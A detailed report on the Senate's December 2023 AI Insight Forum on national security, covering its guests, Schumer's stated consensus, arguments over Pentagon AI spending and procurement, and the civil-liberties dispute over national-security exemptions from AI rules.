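# The Senate AI Insight Forum on national security, December 6, 2023

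## How the forum was convened and who took part

On the afternoon of December 6, 2023, four United States senators held a closed meeting on military and intelligence uses of artificial intelligence (AI). Twenty-one guests took part. Most were defence-technology executives and former officials, and the others included two civil-liberties lawyers and a union president. The meeting was the ninth and last of the AI Insight Forums, which the same four senators had hosted for their colleagues since September. The hosts were Democrats Chuck Schumer of New York, then Majority Leader, and Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, and Republicans Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. They made up the AI Working Group, and in May 2024 they published a policy roadmap that drew on all nine sessions.

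### Why a forum and not a hearing

In a June 2023 speech at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Schumer explained why he wanted AI forums in addition to Congress's usual committee hearings. His office published the speech as *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*. He said Congress had a long history of legislating on labour or health care but almost none on AI, where even the experts were unsure which questions to ask. He also said hearings were too slow. Members make opening statements and then question witnesses five minutes at a time, on different issues, and the technology would have moved on by the time Congress acted. He wanted developers, executives, scientists, advocates and workers to argue with one another in one room, though committees would still write the laws.

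Schumer said at an event in the summer of 2023 that senators would "just listen", VentureBeat reported. Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*, a running record of the series for the news site Tech Policy Press, counted more than sixty-five senators at the first forum, on September 13, where none of them could ask a question. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, told Raw Story that this set a "terrible precedent". Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who stayed away, called it ridiculous to invite such guests and shut out the press.

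Later sessions were looser. Mike Capps, chief executive of the AI company Howso and a guest at the seventh forum, was surprised at how strong the senators' questions were. *2023's most pleasant surprise* (Lazzaro, 2023) reports his view that the closed doors helped because nobody was trying to score a partisan point on television. Capps also saw about 80 congressional staffers taking notes. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group later described the hosts' role as moderating so that experts could challenge each other candidly.

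This arrangement left a thinner public record than a hearing would have. When a Senate subcommittee examined the Pentagon's AI work in March 2019, the Senate published the statements of members and witnesses in a printed volume, *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives Within the Department of Defense* (2019). The forum took no sworn testimony, and no official transcript of it is known. Schumer's office published the guests' written statements on a page titled *Statements From The Ninth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*. The page describes them as "made at the forum", but they are prepared papers, and Axios previewed some of the guests' points before the session began. The statements are therefore good evidence of what the guests wanted from Congress, but they don't reliably show what anyone said that afternoon. The sources for the discussion itself are Schumer's prepared remarks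 and the guests' accounts to reporters, especially Miller.

### The bodies behind the debate

Several of the guests had worked on the subject in earlier government efforts. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, had chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created and which reported in 2021. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, had led the Pentagon's Project Maven and then its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) (Shanahan, 2023, *Written Testimony of Lieutenant General John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan (USAF, Ret.)*). Project Maven began in 2017 by using software to pick out objects in drone video, and the JAIC was to field AI across the military. Gregory Allen of CSIS had been the JAIC's director of strategy and policy (*Written Statement of Gregory C. Allen*). The Pentagon has since merged the JAIC with its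 Defense Digital Service and the office of its chief data officer to form the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO).

Rob Portman, a former Republican senator from Ohio, had founded the Senate AI Caucus with Heinrich in 2019. In *Written Statement of Senator Rob Portman*, Portman (2023) explains that many of the caucus's proposals became law as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defence policy. His footnotes support this by tracing provisions on AI training for the military to three successive defence acts. Many NSCAI recommendations have also become law, he writes, and the commission developed the original plan for a National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power and research tools. Because Congress passes the NDAA every year, senators have good reason to connect their AI proposals to defence.

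### The day's agenda

The forum was the second of two that day. In *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On Today’s Bipartisan AI Insight Forums*, Schumer said the forum on long-term risks would start at 10:30 a.m. and the one on national security at 3:00 p.m., in the Kennedy Caucus Room. In the morning he asked seventeen experts to say, in thirty seconds or less, how likely they thought advanced AI was to end in disaster. His *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023) for that session also raised a question relevant to the afternoon, whether other countries would restrain the most powerful systems if the United States did. Nobody sat on both panels, so the morning's experts were not there to discuss it. Attendees told the Washington Examiner, which covered both sessions in *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*, that the defence panel was "more straightforward".

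Schumer moderated the first part of the afternoon, on innovation and competition with the Chinese government, and Rounds, Young and Heinrich each moderated a later part. In *Senator Schumer Opening Remarks*, Schumer (2023) asked the guests how the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies could buy and maintain the most advanced AI systems, and how government could encourage start-ups to build systems that serve national security. He also promised a discussion of the risks if adversaries got ahead. His agenda was based on the premise that the government should buy more AI, and it did not include limits on the use of AI, though the guests could raise them.

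Miller counted eight references to China, its government or its investors in remarks of roughly 450 words. Schumer directed his first few questions to Schmidt. According to Miller's sources, Schmidt and most of the technology executives answered that government should spend more.

### Who was in the room

The table below groups guests by their main role at the time, or by past office where that was the more likely reason for the invitation. Some guests fit in two rows. Allen is both a researcher and a former official, and Schmidt worked in industry before he chaired the NSCAI.

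| Group | Participants |
|---|---|
| Defence-technology firms (5) | Alex Karp, chief executive of Palantir; Brian Schimpf, chief executive of Anduril; Brandon Tseng, president of Shield AI; Alexandr Wang, chief executive of Scale AI; Scott Philips, chief technology officer of Vannevar Labs |
| Large contractors, their trade body and investors (5) | Horacio Rozanski, chief executive of Booz Allen Hamilton; Bill Chappell, a vice president of Microsoft; Devaki Raj, chief digital and AI officer in Saab's strategy office; Eric Fanning, head of the Aerospace Industries Association; Teresa Carlson of the venture capital firm General Catalyst |
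| Former officials and officers (6) | Eric Schmidt, chair of the Special Competitive Studies Project; Michèle Flournoy, former under secretary of defense for policy; Rob Portman, former senator; Jack Shanahan, retired lieutenant general; John Antal, retired colonel and author; Charles McMillan, retired director of Los Alamos National Laboratory |
| Researchers (2) | Gregory Allen of CSIS; Anna Puglisi of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology |
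| Civil liberties (2) | Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center for Justice; Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union |
| Labour (1) | Matthew Biggs, president of the International Federation of Professional and Technical Engineers |

Schumer's office and Miller disagree about three of these people's jobs. The office listed Flournoy as chief executive of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Miller lists her as its chair and as managing partner of WestExec Advisors, a consultancy, and Axios also gave the WestExec post. The office listed Raj as co-founder of CrowdAI, a start-up, but Raj (2023) explains in *Statement of Devaki Raj* that Saab, the Swedish defence company, had recently acquired CrowdAI and that she now worked for Saab. Miller wrongly calls Tseng chief executive; Tseng (2023) signs *U.S. Senate Artificial Intelligence Insight Forum on National Security* as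 president and co-founder. The roadmap's appendix also wrongly places Carlson at the freight company Flexport, although Carlson (2023) writes on behalf of General Catalyst in *Teresa Carlson, General Catalyst Speaker Statement*. These errors are small, but the two in the official list both leave out a current business role, Flournoy's at a consultancy and Raj's as an executive at a large arms maker.

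Besides the hosts, five senators attended at least part of the session: Republican Bill Cassidy of Louisiana and Democrats Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, John Hickenlooper of Colorado, Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota and Ed Markey of Massachusetts. This was far fewer than the sixty-five who attended in September.

### How balanced was the panel?

Miller judged the forum "perhaps the least balanced" of the nine by sector, with two civil-society groups and one union alongside many technology and defence firms. The "perhaps" is fair, because the ten of 21 guests who came from companies, an investor or a trade association were a smaller share than at the first forum, where Miller says around sixty percent came from high-profile technology companies. Miller had also counted think tanks as civil society in an earlier tally, and doing so here would add Allen and probably Puglisi to that group.

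The balance of the forum depends on how the six former officials and officers are counted. Grouping them with industry brings the total to sixteen of 21. They were not formally there to sell anything, but some agreed with the firms about funding. Shanahan, for example, urged the Pentagon to make bigger bets on AI. Some speakers had also attended an earlier forum. Miller writes that only two speakers, including Schmidt, attended more than one, but the appendix to the roadmap also lists Karp and Fanning at the first forum.

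The hosts answered complaints of this kind by saying they had tried to include everyone. When critics objected to the first guest list, Young asked who was missing from it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate*. The AI Working Group wrote in 2024 that each forum aimed to include AI developers and users from start-ups to established companies, hardware and software suppliers, academia, and civil society, including unions and civil rights leaders. On the day of the forum, Schumer also called the panel "diverse" and mentioned labour and civil rights.

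The ninth panel represented most of the relevant groups reasonably well, though it had no chipmaker and no serving Pentagon or intelligence official. But having at least one person from most groups doesn't address Miller's complaint, which was about proportion. In an afternoon's discussion among 21 people, each group's share of the seats has a large effect on what gets said.

### Schumer's "consensus" and the press conference

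Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Closing Remarks*, listed three areas of consensus, with the caution that they were what he believed them to be:

1. American leadership in AI is an advantage that can strengthen national security.
2. Keeping that lead takes robust investment in the defence AI industry, including more money for research, development and procurement.
3. China is the only country that can compete with the United States on AI innovation, so no effort on AI for national security can ignore it.

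The first and third points repeat his opening remarks almost word for word, and he made those remarks before any guest had spoken. Only the second could have come from the afternoon's discussion, and there is evidence that not everyone agreed with it. Biggs told Miller that when industry guests asked for big bets on AI, he reminded the room that this meant billions of taxpayers' dollars and called for strict oversight. Miller also reports little discussion of whether to raise military AI spending at all, or of the dangers of doing so.

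In its May 2024 summary of the session, the AI Working Group dropped Schumer's earlier caution and wrote that participants "agreed" on staying ahead of adversaries and on robust investment. The examples the group said they highlighted (intelligence insights, cyber capabilities, drones and fighter jets) come almost unchanged from Schumer's opening remarks. The summary omits Patel's and Toomey's concerns about civil liberties, although the summary of the morning session is frank about how far its experts disagreed. Most of the guests probably did share the views attributed to them, but the official account of consensus largely reflects what the hosts already believed before the session.

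Speaking to reporters afterwards, Schumer repeated the points about China and investment. He said he did not expect Congress to legislate in every area of AI, but that work on bills had begun. Rounds said the group had "five or six" bills in mind, according to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year*, but he would not name them, because committees would be slower to take up ideas that the four hosts had already claimed. FedScoop's *With AI development, Schumer says U.S. needs to hold competitive edge* reported that Rounds also pointed to the Department of Energy, whose laboratories work on nuclear weapons, as a source of AI expertise for defence.

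Rounds told reporters that year's NDAA was "not going to be enough," and he wanted Congress to start from AI every year. The leaders of the two armed services committees unveiled the final text the next day, December 7, according to the law firm Akin Gump's newsletter *“Group of Four” Senators Convene AI Forums* (2023). The text contained several provisions on AI, but the forum came too late to influence them much.

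## The case for more money and faster buying

Schumer's call for robust investment matched what most of the guests had asked for in writing. They believed that AI would decide which countries have the strongest militaries, that China was investing heavily in it, and that the Pentagon was too slow to buy it. They agreed less about how much more money was needed and whether money was the main problem.

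### Ukraine and China

In *The AI-Enabled Future of U.S. National Security*, Schmidt warned that within the next decade American forces could lose the technical edge they have held for more than seventy years. He argued that to keep it, they had to adopt AI across their missions and work out new ways of fighting with it. Tseng, whose company makes software that flies military aircraft without a pilot, compared the contest to the race to build the atomic bomb.

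Both Schmidt and Shanahan pointed to the war in Ukraine. Schmidt had travelled there and concluded that cheap drones, sensors and commercial software left troops with nowhere to hide. He wrote that a $5,000 drone can easily destroy a $5 million tank, and that drones should be able to replace most tanks. Shanahan was more cautious. He thought the side that updates its software fastest gains an advantage, but he expected older weapons, such as the Javelin anti-tank missile, to stay in service: "It is not AI or Javelins; it is AI and Javelins." His view is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on predicting which weapons will become obsolete.

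Wang (2023) made the fullest case about China in *Written Statement for the National Security AI Insight Forum*. He called AI "China's Apollo Project" and thought China was ahead in computer vision, the software that interprets images, which matters for drones. He wrote that the United States led in large language models, the systems behind chatbots, but that China was following fast.

### How much the Pentagon was spending

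Karp (2023), in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, made the simplest version of the budget argument. President Biden had requested $842 billion for the Pentagon for fiscal year 2024, including $1.8 billion, or about 0.2 percent, for AI. Karp wanted 1 percent, or $8.42 billion, which is nearly five times as much. He doesn't explain why 1 percent would be the right amount.

Wang used the same $1.8 billion, but he called it an all-time high and was more concerned with what it bought. His own requests were specific:

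- $500 million to prepare government data for use in AI, including $300 million for the Pentagon
- $100 million for testing and evaluating AI
- $200 million for putting AI into use "within each of the military services"

The total is $0.8 billion if the last item means $200 million altogether, or $1.6 billion if it means $200 million for each of the Pentagon's five services. Both are well short of the extra $6.6 billion that Karp wanted.

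Tseng started from a different figure, the $4 billion that the Pentagon claimed to be spending on AI. He wrote that he saw almost no programs of record that were built on AI and aimed at deterring adversaries, and he wondered where the money was going. A program of record is an acquisition effort with its own approved requirement and continuing budget line, unlike a pilot project. Tseng's complaint is a problem for Karp's proposal, because a Pentagon that can't turn $4 billion into lasting programs may not do much better with $8 billion.

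The two totals may not measure the same thing. Tseng gives no source for his, but it may include drones and other autonomous systems. *Harnessed Lightning*, a report from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compiles estimates of the Pentagon's spending in 2020 (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021). These range from $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion for AI, with another $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion for unmanned and autonomous systems. The combined range, $2.5 billion to $4.8 billion, includes Tseng's figure.

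Even without the drones, AI spending is hard to define. Fedasiuk and colleagues note that the Pentagon's definition of AI is broad enough to include decades-old autopilots. AI is also often one component of something larger. Allen compares it to electricity, and it would be hard to say what share of the defence budget goes on electricity-related equipment. If Congress set a 1 percent target, the Pentagon could meet part of it by relabelling what it already buys.

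### Wang's figures for China

Wang wrote that China's military spending on AI in 2020 was "proportionally" ten times that of the United States. His footnote cites *Harnessed Lightning*, which doesn't support so large a gap.

Fedasiuk and colleagues searched 18,354 public equipment contracts from 2020, awarded by units of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and Chinese state-owned defence companies, and found that 343, or 1.9 percent, related to AI or autonomy. They applied roughly that share to the PLA's estimated equipment budget of $86 billion to get at least $1.6 billion a year. They call this a floor because the biggest projects are probably classified and much of the money goes to research. Earlier CSET work had estimated Chinese defence research in AI at no more than about $2.7 billion in 2018. From these figures, they judged that Chinese military spending on AI was "likely on par" with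 American spending.

Wang said "proportionally", so the relevant comparison is with each country's defence budget. He gives no calculation, but he may have divided the report's 1.9 percent by the Pentagon's 0.2 percent. If so, he compared AI and autonomy's share of the number of Chinese equipment contracts with AI's share of the whole American defence budget, which also covers salaries and fuel. A fairer comparison would still put China ahead. China's $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion is roughly 0.8 to 1.3 percent of its official budget of $209 billion. The American estimates for AI and autonomy together come to between 0.3 and 0.7 percent of a budget of a little over $700 billion. China's share would then be anywhere from slightly larger to about four times as large.

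Wang's other comparison, $14.75 billion for China in 2023 against $5.5 billion for the United States, covers government spending on AI in general, so it can't show which military was spending more.

Part of the case for urgency still holds after these corrections. Fedasiuk and colleagues did warn, as Wang says, that Chinese advances would create new vulnerabilities for American forces in the Indo-Pacific. But Shanahan, who also wanted much more money for AI, firmly rejected the idea that the United States had lost the race. In his experience, the PLA had similar trouble expanding AI projects beyond the pilot stage. *Harnessed Lightning* reports, for example, that the PLA has little combat experience and has struggled to get some of the data that weapons need to recognise targets by radar. CSET has since published another study of such obstacles, *China's Military AI Roadblocks*. Shanahan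 asked the intelligence agencies for regularly updated comparisons of American, Chinese and Russian military AI, including funding. Better official figures would have made Wang's claim much easier to check.

### Why the Pentagon buys slowly

The delay starts with the budget. The president usually sends a budget to Congress in February, but Wang points out that work on it begins about 18 months earlier. ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, after the Pentagon had to settle its plans for fiscal 2024, so the Pentagon's request for that year contained no money specifically for large language models. Fiscal 2024 began in October 2023, and by the time of the forum Congress still hadn't passed the year's defence spending bill.

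A start-up can often get a small research contract sooner than this and run a successful pilot. To sell on a large scale, it usually needs a place in a program of record, which means waiting for an approved requirement and a budget line. Many firms run out of money during this wait, which people in the industry call the "valley of death". Allen had seen the problem while working at the Pentagon, where AI projects outside programs of record often struggled to find an organisation that could sustain them after development.

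The rules on "colors of money" make this harder. Congress divides the defence budget into separate accounts for research, procurement, operations and other purposes, and officials generally can't spend money from one account on another's purposes. This suits a tank, which goes through design, production and maintenance in turn, better than AI software, which developers keep changing while people use it. Allen was most worried about the combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations. He writes that the rules on money and staffing make it hard for them to give developers feedback and discourage them from sharing the operational data that AI systems need.

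Software also needs security accreditation before it can run on government networks. For cloud products this includes FedRAMP, the federal government's security approval scheme, and the Pentagon has its own "Impact Levels" for more sensitive data. Karp thought the cost and length of this process were a less visible part of the valley of death. The AI company Moveworks spent three and a half years and $8.5 million getting FedRAMP status, according to later testimony to Congress reported by News From The States.

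*Written Statement of Dr. Scott Philips* (2023) shows how these delays add up. Vannevar Labs proposed an AI project to the Pentagon in June 2022, with the unit's commanding officer in support. The Pentagon selected it in February 2023 but had still not signed a contract by December. The plan then allowed three years of work towards permission to operate on a classified network, so Philips didn't expect the software to be available there before 2027. Much of the technology could change in the five years after the proposal, though this is one company's account of one project.

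Even when the Pentagon buys software, it may buy it too late. Tseng writes that most programs pay for the hardware and then add software as an afterthought, or not at all. At Project Maven and the JAIC, Shanahan found limits to what AI could do as a "sidecar" to an older weapon. Allen adds that each program of record traditionally supplies its own computing equipment, which leaves operations centres full of one-of-a-kind systems that have trouble sharing data.

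### What they wanted Congress to change

Karp's main remedy was to legally require the Pentagon to buy a commercial product whenever one was available and AI software was the core of the purchase. He also wanted Congress to require it to buy software from firms that specialise in software. He suggested that established companies use approvals they already hold to take on the slowest and most expensive accreditation tasks for start-ups.

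Allen wanted more money too, but he thought the Pentagon's policies and processes were a bigger barrier than the state of the technology. He proposed four reforms:

1. Steady funding for computing and data systems that a whole service, or the whole department, can share. His model was Platform One, the Air Force's shared system for developing and running software.
2. New programs of record for a few important uses of AI, such as the cheap drones in Replicator, a Pentagon initiative from August 2023 to field autonomous systems quickly.
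3. Changes to the requirements process and the colors of money, so that combatant commands can help develop and evaluate AI.
4. Career paths that let soldiers and civilians win promotion through skill in AI.

Allen's second reform could conflict with Karp's wish for a large and rapid increase. Allen argued that the Pentagon had far more opportunities to use AI than it could pursue at once, so it had to choose among them. Chappell was more expansive. In *The Role of AI in National Security*, he proposed a "more aggressive" version of Replicator that would start six to twelve AI projects a year, and central funds that agencies could compete for.

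Shanahan wanted the services to include AI in programs of record as early in development as possible. He supported a "commercial first" approach with limited exceptions, but he viewed the traditional arms makers, which have security clearances and can build weapons in large numbers, more favourably than Karp did. He also wanted new money to depend on the services showing that their requests fitted the national defence strategy.

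The guests also had different ideas about what to buy. Tseng wanted to spend the money on AI pilots for the battlefield, while Philips thought AI was better suited to analysing large amounts of information. Carlson saw the price and scarcity of computing power as the biggest constraint on AI companies, and warned that hasty deployment could set the technology back.

Press reports are the main source for Flournoy's proposals. Axios reported that she planned to argue for a "common digital infrastructure", with shared data standards, cloud systems and secure software. After the forum, she told Miller that the guests had discussed faster security clearances and new ways to bring technical people into government, such as a digital service academy and a civilian version of the university programme that trains military officers. Shanahan suggested more staff exchanges with technology companies.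 Allen thought recruitment was only part of the problem, because the few AI experts already in government spent too much time fighting bureaucracy.

### Biggs's objections and the companies' interests

Biggs wanted strict oversight of any "big bets" partly because, as he told Miller, the money would go to "something that we're not even sure about". In *Statement of Matthew Biggs*, he also argued that the Pentagon had already outsourced too much. He wrote that once it hands a skill to contractors, the skill is "gone for good" and officials struggle to supervise the work, especially in information technology. He wanted a rule that a contractor's AI could never replace federal employees in "inherently governmental" work or closely connected jobs.

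Biggs's main example was the Army Corps of Engineers, which was moving control of hydroelectric dams from staff on site to a central location and planned to do the same with river locks. He thought this would cost union jobs and create an attractive target for hackers. The example is more about automation and remote control than AI, but it shows the kind of decision on which he wanted Congress to consult workers. He also disagreed with the technology companies about talent. He wanted firms that took public money for AI to train and hire people already in the United States rather than rely on visas for foreign workers.

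Biggs had an interest too, since his union's 90,000 members include tens of thousands of defence workers, but the companies had more to gain. Palantir sells commercial software to the Pentagon, so Karp's mandate would have favoured it both as a commercial supplier and as a software specialist. Scale AI prepares data and tests AI models, and two of Wang's three requests concerned that work. Shield AI sells the kind of autonomy software that Tseng wanted in every program's budget from the start. Microsoft sells AI models and the computing power to run them. Rozanski (2023), in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, describes Booz Allen as the leading provider of AI services to the federal government, and the firm also invests in start-ups. Carlson writes that General Catalyst had put hundreds of millions of dollars into AI companies that year, and Schmidt disclosed investments in many companies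 that make AI models.

Their account of the obstacles may still be right. Allen and Shanahan, the two former JAIC officials, described many of the same problems, and they did not attend on behalf of a company. The conflict of interest matters more for the proposed remedies. Under Karp's mandate, for example, somebody would have to decide whether a commercial product met the military's need. If the Pentagon had lost its own engineers, as Biggs feared, it would depend on contractors for that judgement too.

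### Spending and purchasing since 2023

The Pentagon has reached Karp's 1 percent only if drones count as AI. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025) reported a request of $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy, out of a total of $1.01 trillion. The $13.4 billion included $9.4 billion for aerial drones, $1.7 billion for vessels and $734 million for underwater systems. This left less than $1.6 billion for everything else, including AI software that isn't part of a vehicle.

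The fiscal 2027 request is far larger. The *Budget Overview* (2026) from the Department of War, the administration's new name for the Defense Department, puts the total at $1.5 trillion. That includes $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, up from $225.9 million the year before, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). The group is the successor to Replicator, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026).

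| Budget request | Amount | Share of the Pentagon's total request |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024, AI | $1.8 billion | 0.2% |
| Karp's target for fiscal 2024 | $8.42 billion | 1% |
| Fiscal 2026, AI and autonomy | $13.4 billion | 1.3% |
| Fiscal 2026, without the drones and vessels listed above | under $1.6 billion | under 0.2% |
| Fiscal 2027, autonomous warfare group alone | $54.6 billion | 3.6% |

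The Pentagon's requests have passed Karp's target on the broad measure. If only the remainder counts, AI's share in fiscal 2026 was no higher than in 2023. Karp asked for the money to support troops with "the most advanced forms of commercial software", so he could reasonably say that a budget for drones doesn't fully meet his request, although drones do need software.

These are also requests, which Congress can refuse. The Department of War's *DoW FY2027 Mandatory Funding Overview* lists $102.5 billion for "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy" within a separate request for $350 billion of mandatory funds. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon asked Congress to provide those funds through reconciliation. Reconciliation lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority, but the money comes outside the normal yearly spending bills. A one-off bill wouldn't by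 itself give AI projects the steady funding that Allen wanted.

The executive branch has moved towards several of the guests' purchasing proposals. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to prefer its software acquisition pathway, a faster process for software that developers update continually. The next month President Trump signed an executive order that gave commercial products first preference in defence purchasing. This is close to Karp's mandate, but a preference leaves officials more discretion. In November 2025 Hegseth announced that each group of related weapons programs would have a single executive with wider authority over it. These orders can't abolish the colors of money, because Congress creates the separate accounts.

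Officials have some flexibility within those accounts. At the 2027 budget briefing, one said the Pentagon could buy equipment with research money, though it typically wouldn't buy a large quantity of one item that way, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD plans largest-ever investment in drones, anti-drone weapons* (2026).

According to the House Armed Services Committee Democrats' *Opening Statement (As Prepared)*, the CDAO now works under the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Shanahan had recommended that it concentrate on the combatant commands' most pressing problems, and there are signs that it does. Stanley (2026) told the House in May that the office had met requests from Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, for commercial data in under 24 hours. The office was also installing computing equipment with forward-deployed units and linking it to the Maven Smart System,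 a Palantir product that grew out of Project Maven.

The dependence on contractors that worried Biggs remains a concern. Senator Warren's office (2025) noted that the Pentagon had awarded $9 billion in cloud contracts to just four companies: Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon. New White House guidelines encouraged federal agencies to avoid being locked in to one supplier. On talent, an executive order has directed the government's personnel office to expand cybersecurity hiring through the U.S. Tech Force, a federal recruitment scheme, according to *America's military is racing to integrate AI*, an analysis by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

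## The dispute over safeguards and exemptions

Buying AI faster would have put more of it into agencies that were mostly exempt from the government's general AI rules. The forum's two civil-liberties lawyers, Patel (2023) in *AI Insight Forum* and Toomey (2023) in *Statement of Patrick Toomey*, asked the senators to extend those rules to national security. But Tseng wanted Congress to write similar exemptions into future laws.

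### The rules in late 2023

In 2022 Congress passed the Advancing American AI Act, which required most agencies to keep an inventory of their uses of AI. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a broad order on the safe use of AI. The White House budget office then published a draft memorandum that would have a chief AI officer oversee each agency's systems. AI that could affect people's rights or safety would have to follow minimum practices, such as an assessment of its likely impact before use.

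Patel found three sets of exceptions in these documents. The draft memorandum repeated all of them.

| What the exception covered | Where it came from | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agencies and, in part, the Defense Department | The 2022 Act | Intelligence agencies were exempt from the whole Act, and the Defense Department didn't have to keep an inventory |
| Sensitive law-enforcement, national-security and other protected information | The 2022 Act | Other agencies could leave it out of their public inventories |
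| National security systems | Order 14110 | These systems fell outside the general rules and awaited a separate memorandum |

"National security system" is a legal category that covers intelligence activities, classified systems and weapons. The draft exempted these systems from the chief AI officers' oversight and from the minimum practices. Agencies also wouldn't have to list them publicly, even if officials had already described them in testimony to Congress.

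Systems with sensitive law-enforcement information got a weaker exemption. A chief AI officer could waive a minimum practice that would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Patel thought officials would meet this standard too easily, and the public wouldn't see the waivers.

### The evidence from surveillance and border screening

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ran at least twelve programmes to monitor social media, and Patel cited the government's own reviews to show how little they achieved. In a 2016 brief on refugee screening, DHS concluded that checking social media had turned up no clear links to security concerns, even for applicants whom other checks had flagged as possible threats. The next year the department's inspector general found that DHS hadn't measured whether its pilot programmes worked. Most recently, intelligence officials who used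 social media to vet visa applicants concluded that it added "no value".

These reviews mostly tested whether social media posts are useful for screening, and they provide less evidence about any particular AI tool. Better software might get more out of the posts, but an agency would have to test it to find out, and the draft rules would have required that testing.

The monitoring also affected people nobody suspected of a crime. In 2020 the DHS intelligence office compiled dossiers on racial justice protesters and shared them with police. It used a tool called Tangles, whose maker advertises that it can infer people's "sentiments" from their posts. In a later review, DHS lawyers found that some staff didn't understand the difference between protected speech and a threat.

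Patel's other main example was face recognition at the FBI, which could search more than 640 million photos by 2019. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reported in 2016 that the FBI had tested how often its system found a person who was in the database, though only in one scenario. The FBI hadn't tested how often the system matched a face to the wrong person, and argued that such false positives couldn't occur because the system only produced leads.

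However, a search could return up to 50 candidates. If they are all different people, at least 49 are wrong, and an agent has to work out which. GAO reported in 2023 that the FBI had trained almost none of the agents who used Clearview AI, a commercial tool that searches photos collected from the internet. The finding about false positives was seven years old by the forum, but the 2023 report suggests that the FBI was still careless about agents' use of the technology.

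Toomey focused on the Automated Targeting System, which DHS uses to assess whether travellers pose a threat. It applies secret rules to biographical and other data, and its results can lead to long detentions at the border, intrusive searches or unexplained visa refusals. DHS had published no data on the system's reliability and didn't notify the people affected. Toomey also worried that the system relied on terrorism watchlists, some of which disproportionately list Muslims.

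This example fits the argument about exemptions less well. Customs and Border Protection, the part of DHS that runs the system, isn't an intelligence agency, and the draft memorandum listed risk assessments of people entering the country as a use that needed safeguards. The rules might have applied to the system unless DHS treated it as a national security system or waived them. The FBI and the DHS intelligence office are part of the intelligence community, so they were much more likely to be exempt.

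### What Patel and Toomey asked for

Both lawyers wanted national security agencies to follow the same baseline rules as everyone else. Toomey would have allowed exceptions only for specific uses, with a public justification for each. He wanted senators to first press Biden to extend the draft memorandum, and to legislate if that failed. Patel wanted Congress to state clearly that the rules applied.

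She also asked for independent oversight modelled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes. Congress could widen that board's remit to other uses of AI or create a new body. She wanted DHS and the FBI, with the Attorney General's approval, to set up better ways for people to challenge being wrongly flagged by an AI system. She also wanted a privacy law with strict limits on the personal data agencies get from companies.

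Toomey pointed out that the NSCAI, which Schmidt had chaired, had recommended some of the same safeguards in 2021. The commission's main purpose was to speed up the adoption of AI, but it also wanted national security agencies to assess how their AI would affect free expression, equal protection and privacy, and to publish fuller privacy assessments. Toomey wrote that the government had ignored this advice.

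Patel and Toomey repeated their case later that month in Just Security's *National Security Carve-Outs Undermine AI Regulations*. They wrote that the vast majority of executives and former officials at the forum had called for agencies to adopt AI rapidly.

### The case for separate military rules

Tseng called the exemptions in Executive Order 14110 "a wise step" and asked for "appropriate regulatory waivers" in future laws. He thought Congress should distinguish consumer products from AI built for the military, and he believed China would not restrain its own military AI. But he didn't want untested weapons, and he wrote that the military and the public had to be able to trust an AI pilot, especially one that carries out strikes.

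Brian Schimpf of Anduril, which makes drones and other autonomous weapons, argued in his written statement that Congress should regulate how the military uses AI systems, not how companies develop them. This makes some sense because the same image-recognition software might guide a rescue drone or a missile. The approach works less well when development introduces a fault the user can't see, for example through biased training data.

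Both men relied on existing Pentagon rules. The most important was Directive 3000.09, the 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons, which the Pentagon revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate", so the level can vary with the weapon and the situation.

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons allows weapons that select and attack targets on their own, and it doesn't require a person to approve every shot. A commander may exercise the judgement the policy requires when deciding where and when to activate the weapon. Senior officials must review many such weapons before development and again before use, and the weapons must pass realistic tests. Tseng noted that weapons of this kind aren't new. He described the Tomahawk anti-ship missile of the 1980s,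 which could search for Soviet ships and attack them, as arguably the first fully autonomous weapon in service.

The directive is a reasonable answer to the charge that autonomous weapons had no rules. But it is the Pentagon's own policy, so a defence secretary can change it without Congress, and it does not cover the FBI's facial recognition searches. Tseng also mentioned Pentagon guidance on ethics and privacy, but Toomey noted that the department's new toolkit for responsible AI was voluntary.

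The two sides were largely discussing different things. Patel and Toomey wrote about surveillance of people in the United States and barely mentioned weapons, while Tseng wrote about aircraft in combat and didn't discuss surveillance at home. Congress could have given each side most of what it wanted by applying the general rules to AI that affects people in the country and writing separate rules for weapons.

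The exemptions made this harder because they covered a drone and a domestic intelligence database in the same way. There was also some real conflict, because Toomey approved of the draft memorandum's list of AI that could endanger safety. That list included software that controls the movement of vehicles, so it would probably have covered Shield AI's piloting software if Congress had applied it to the military unchanged.

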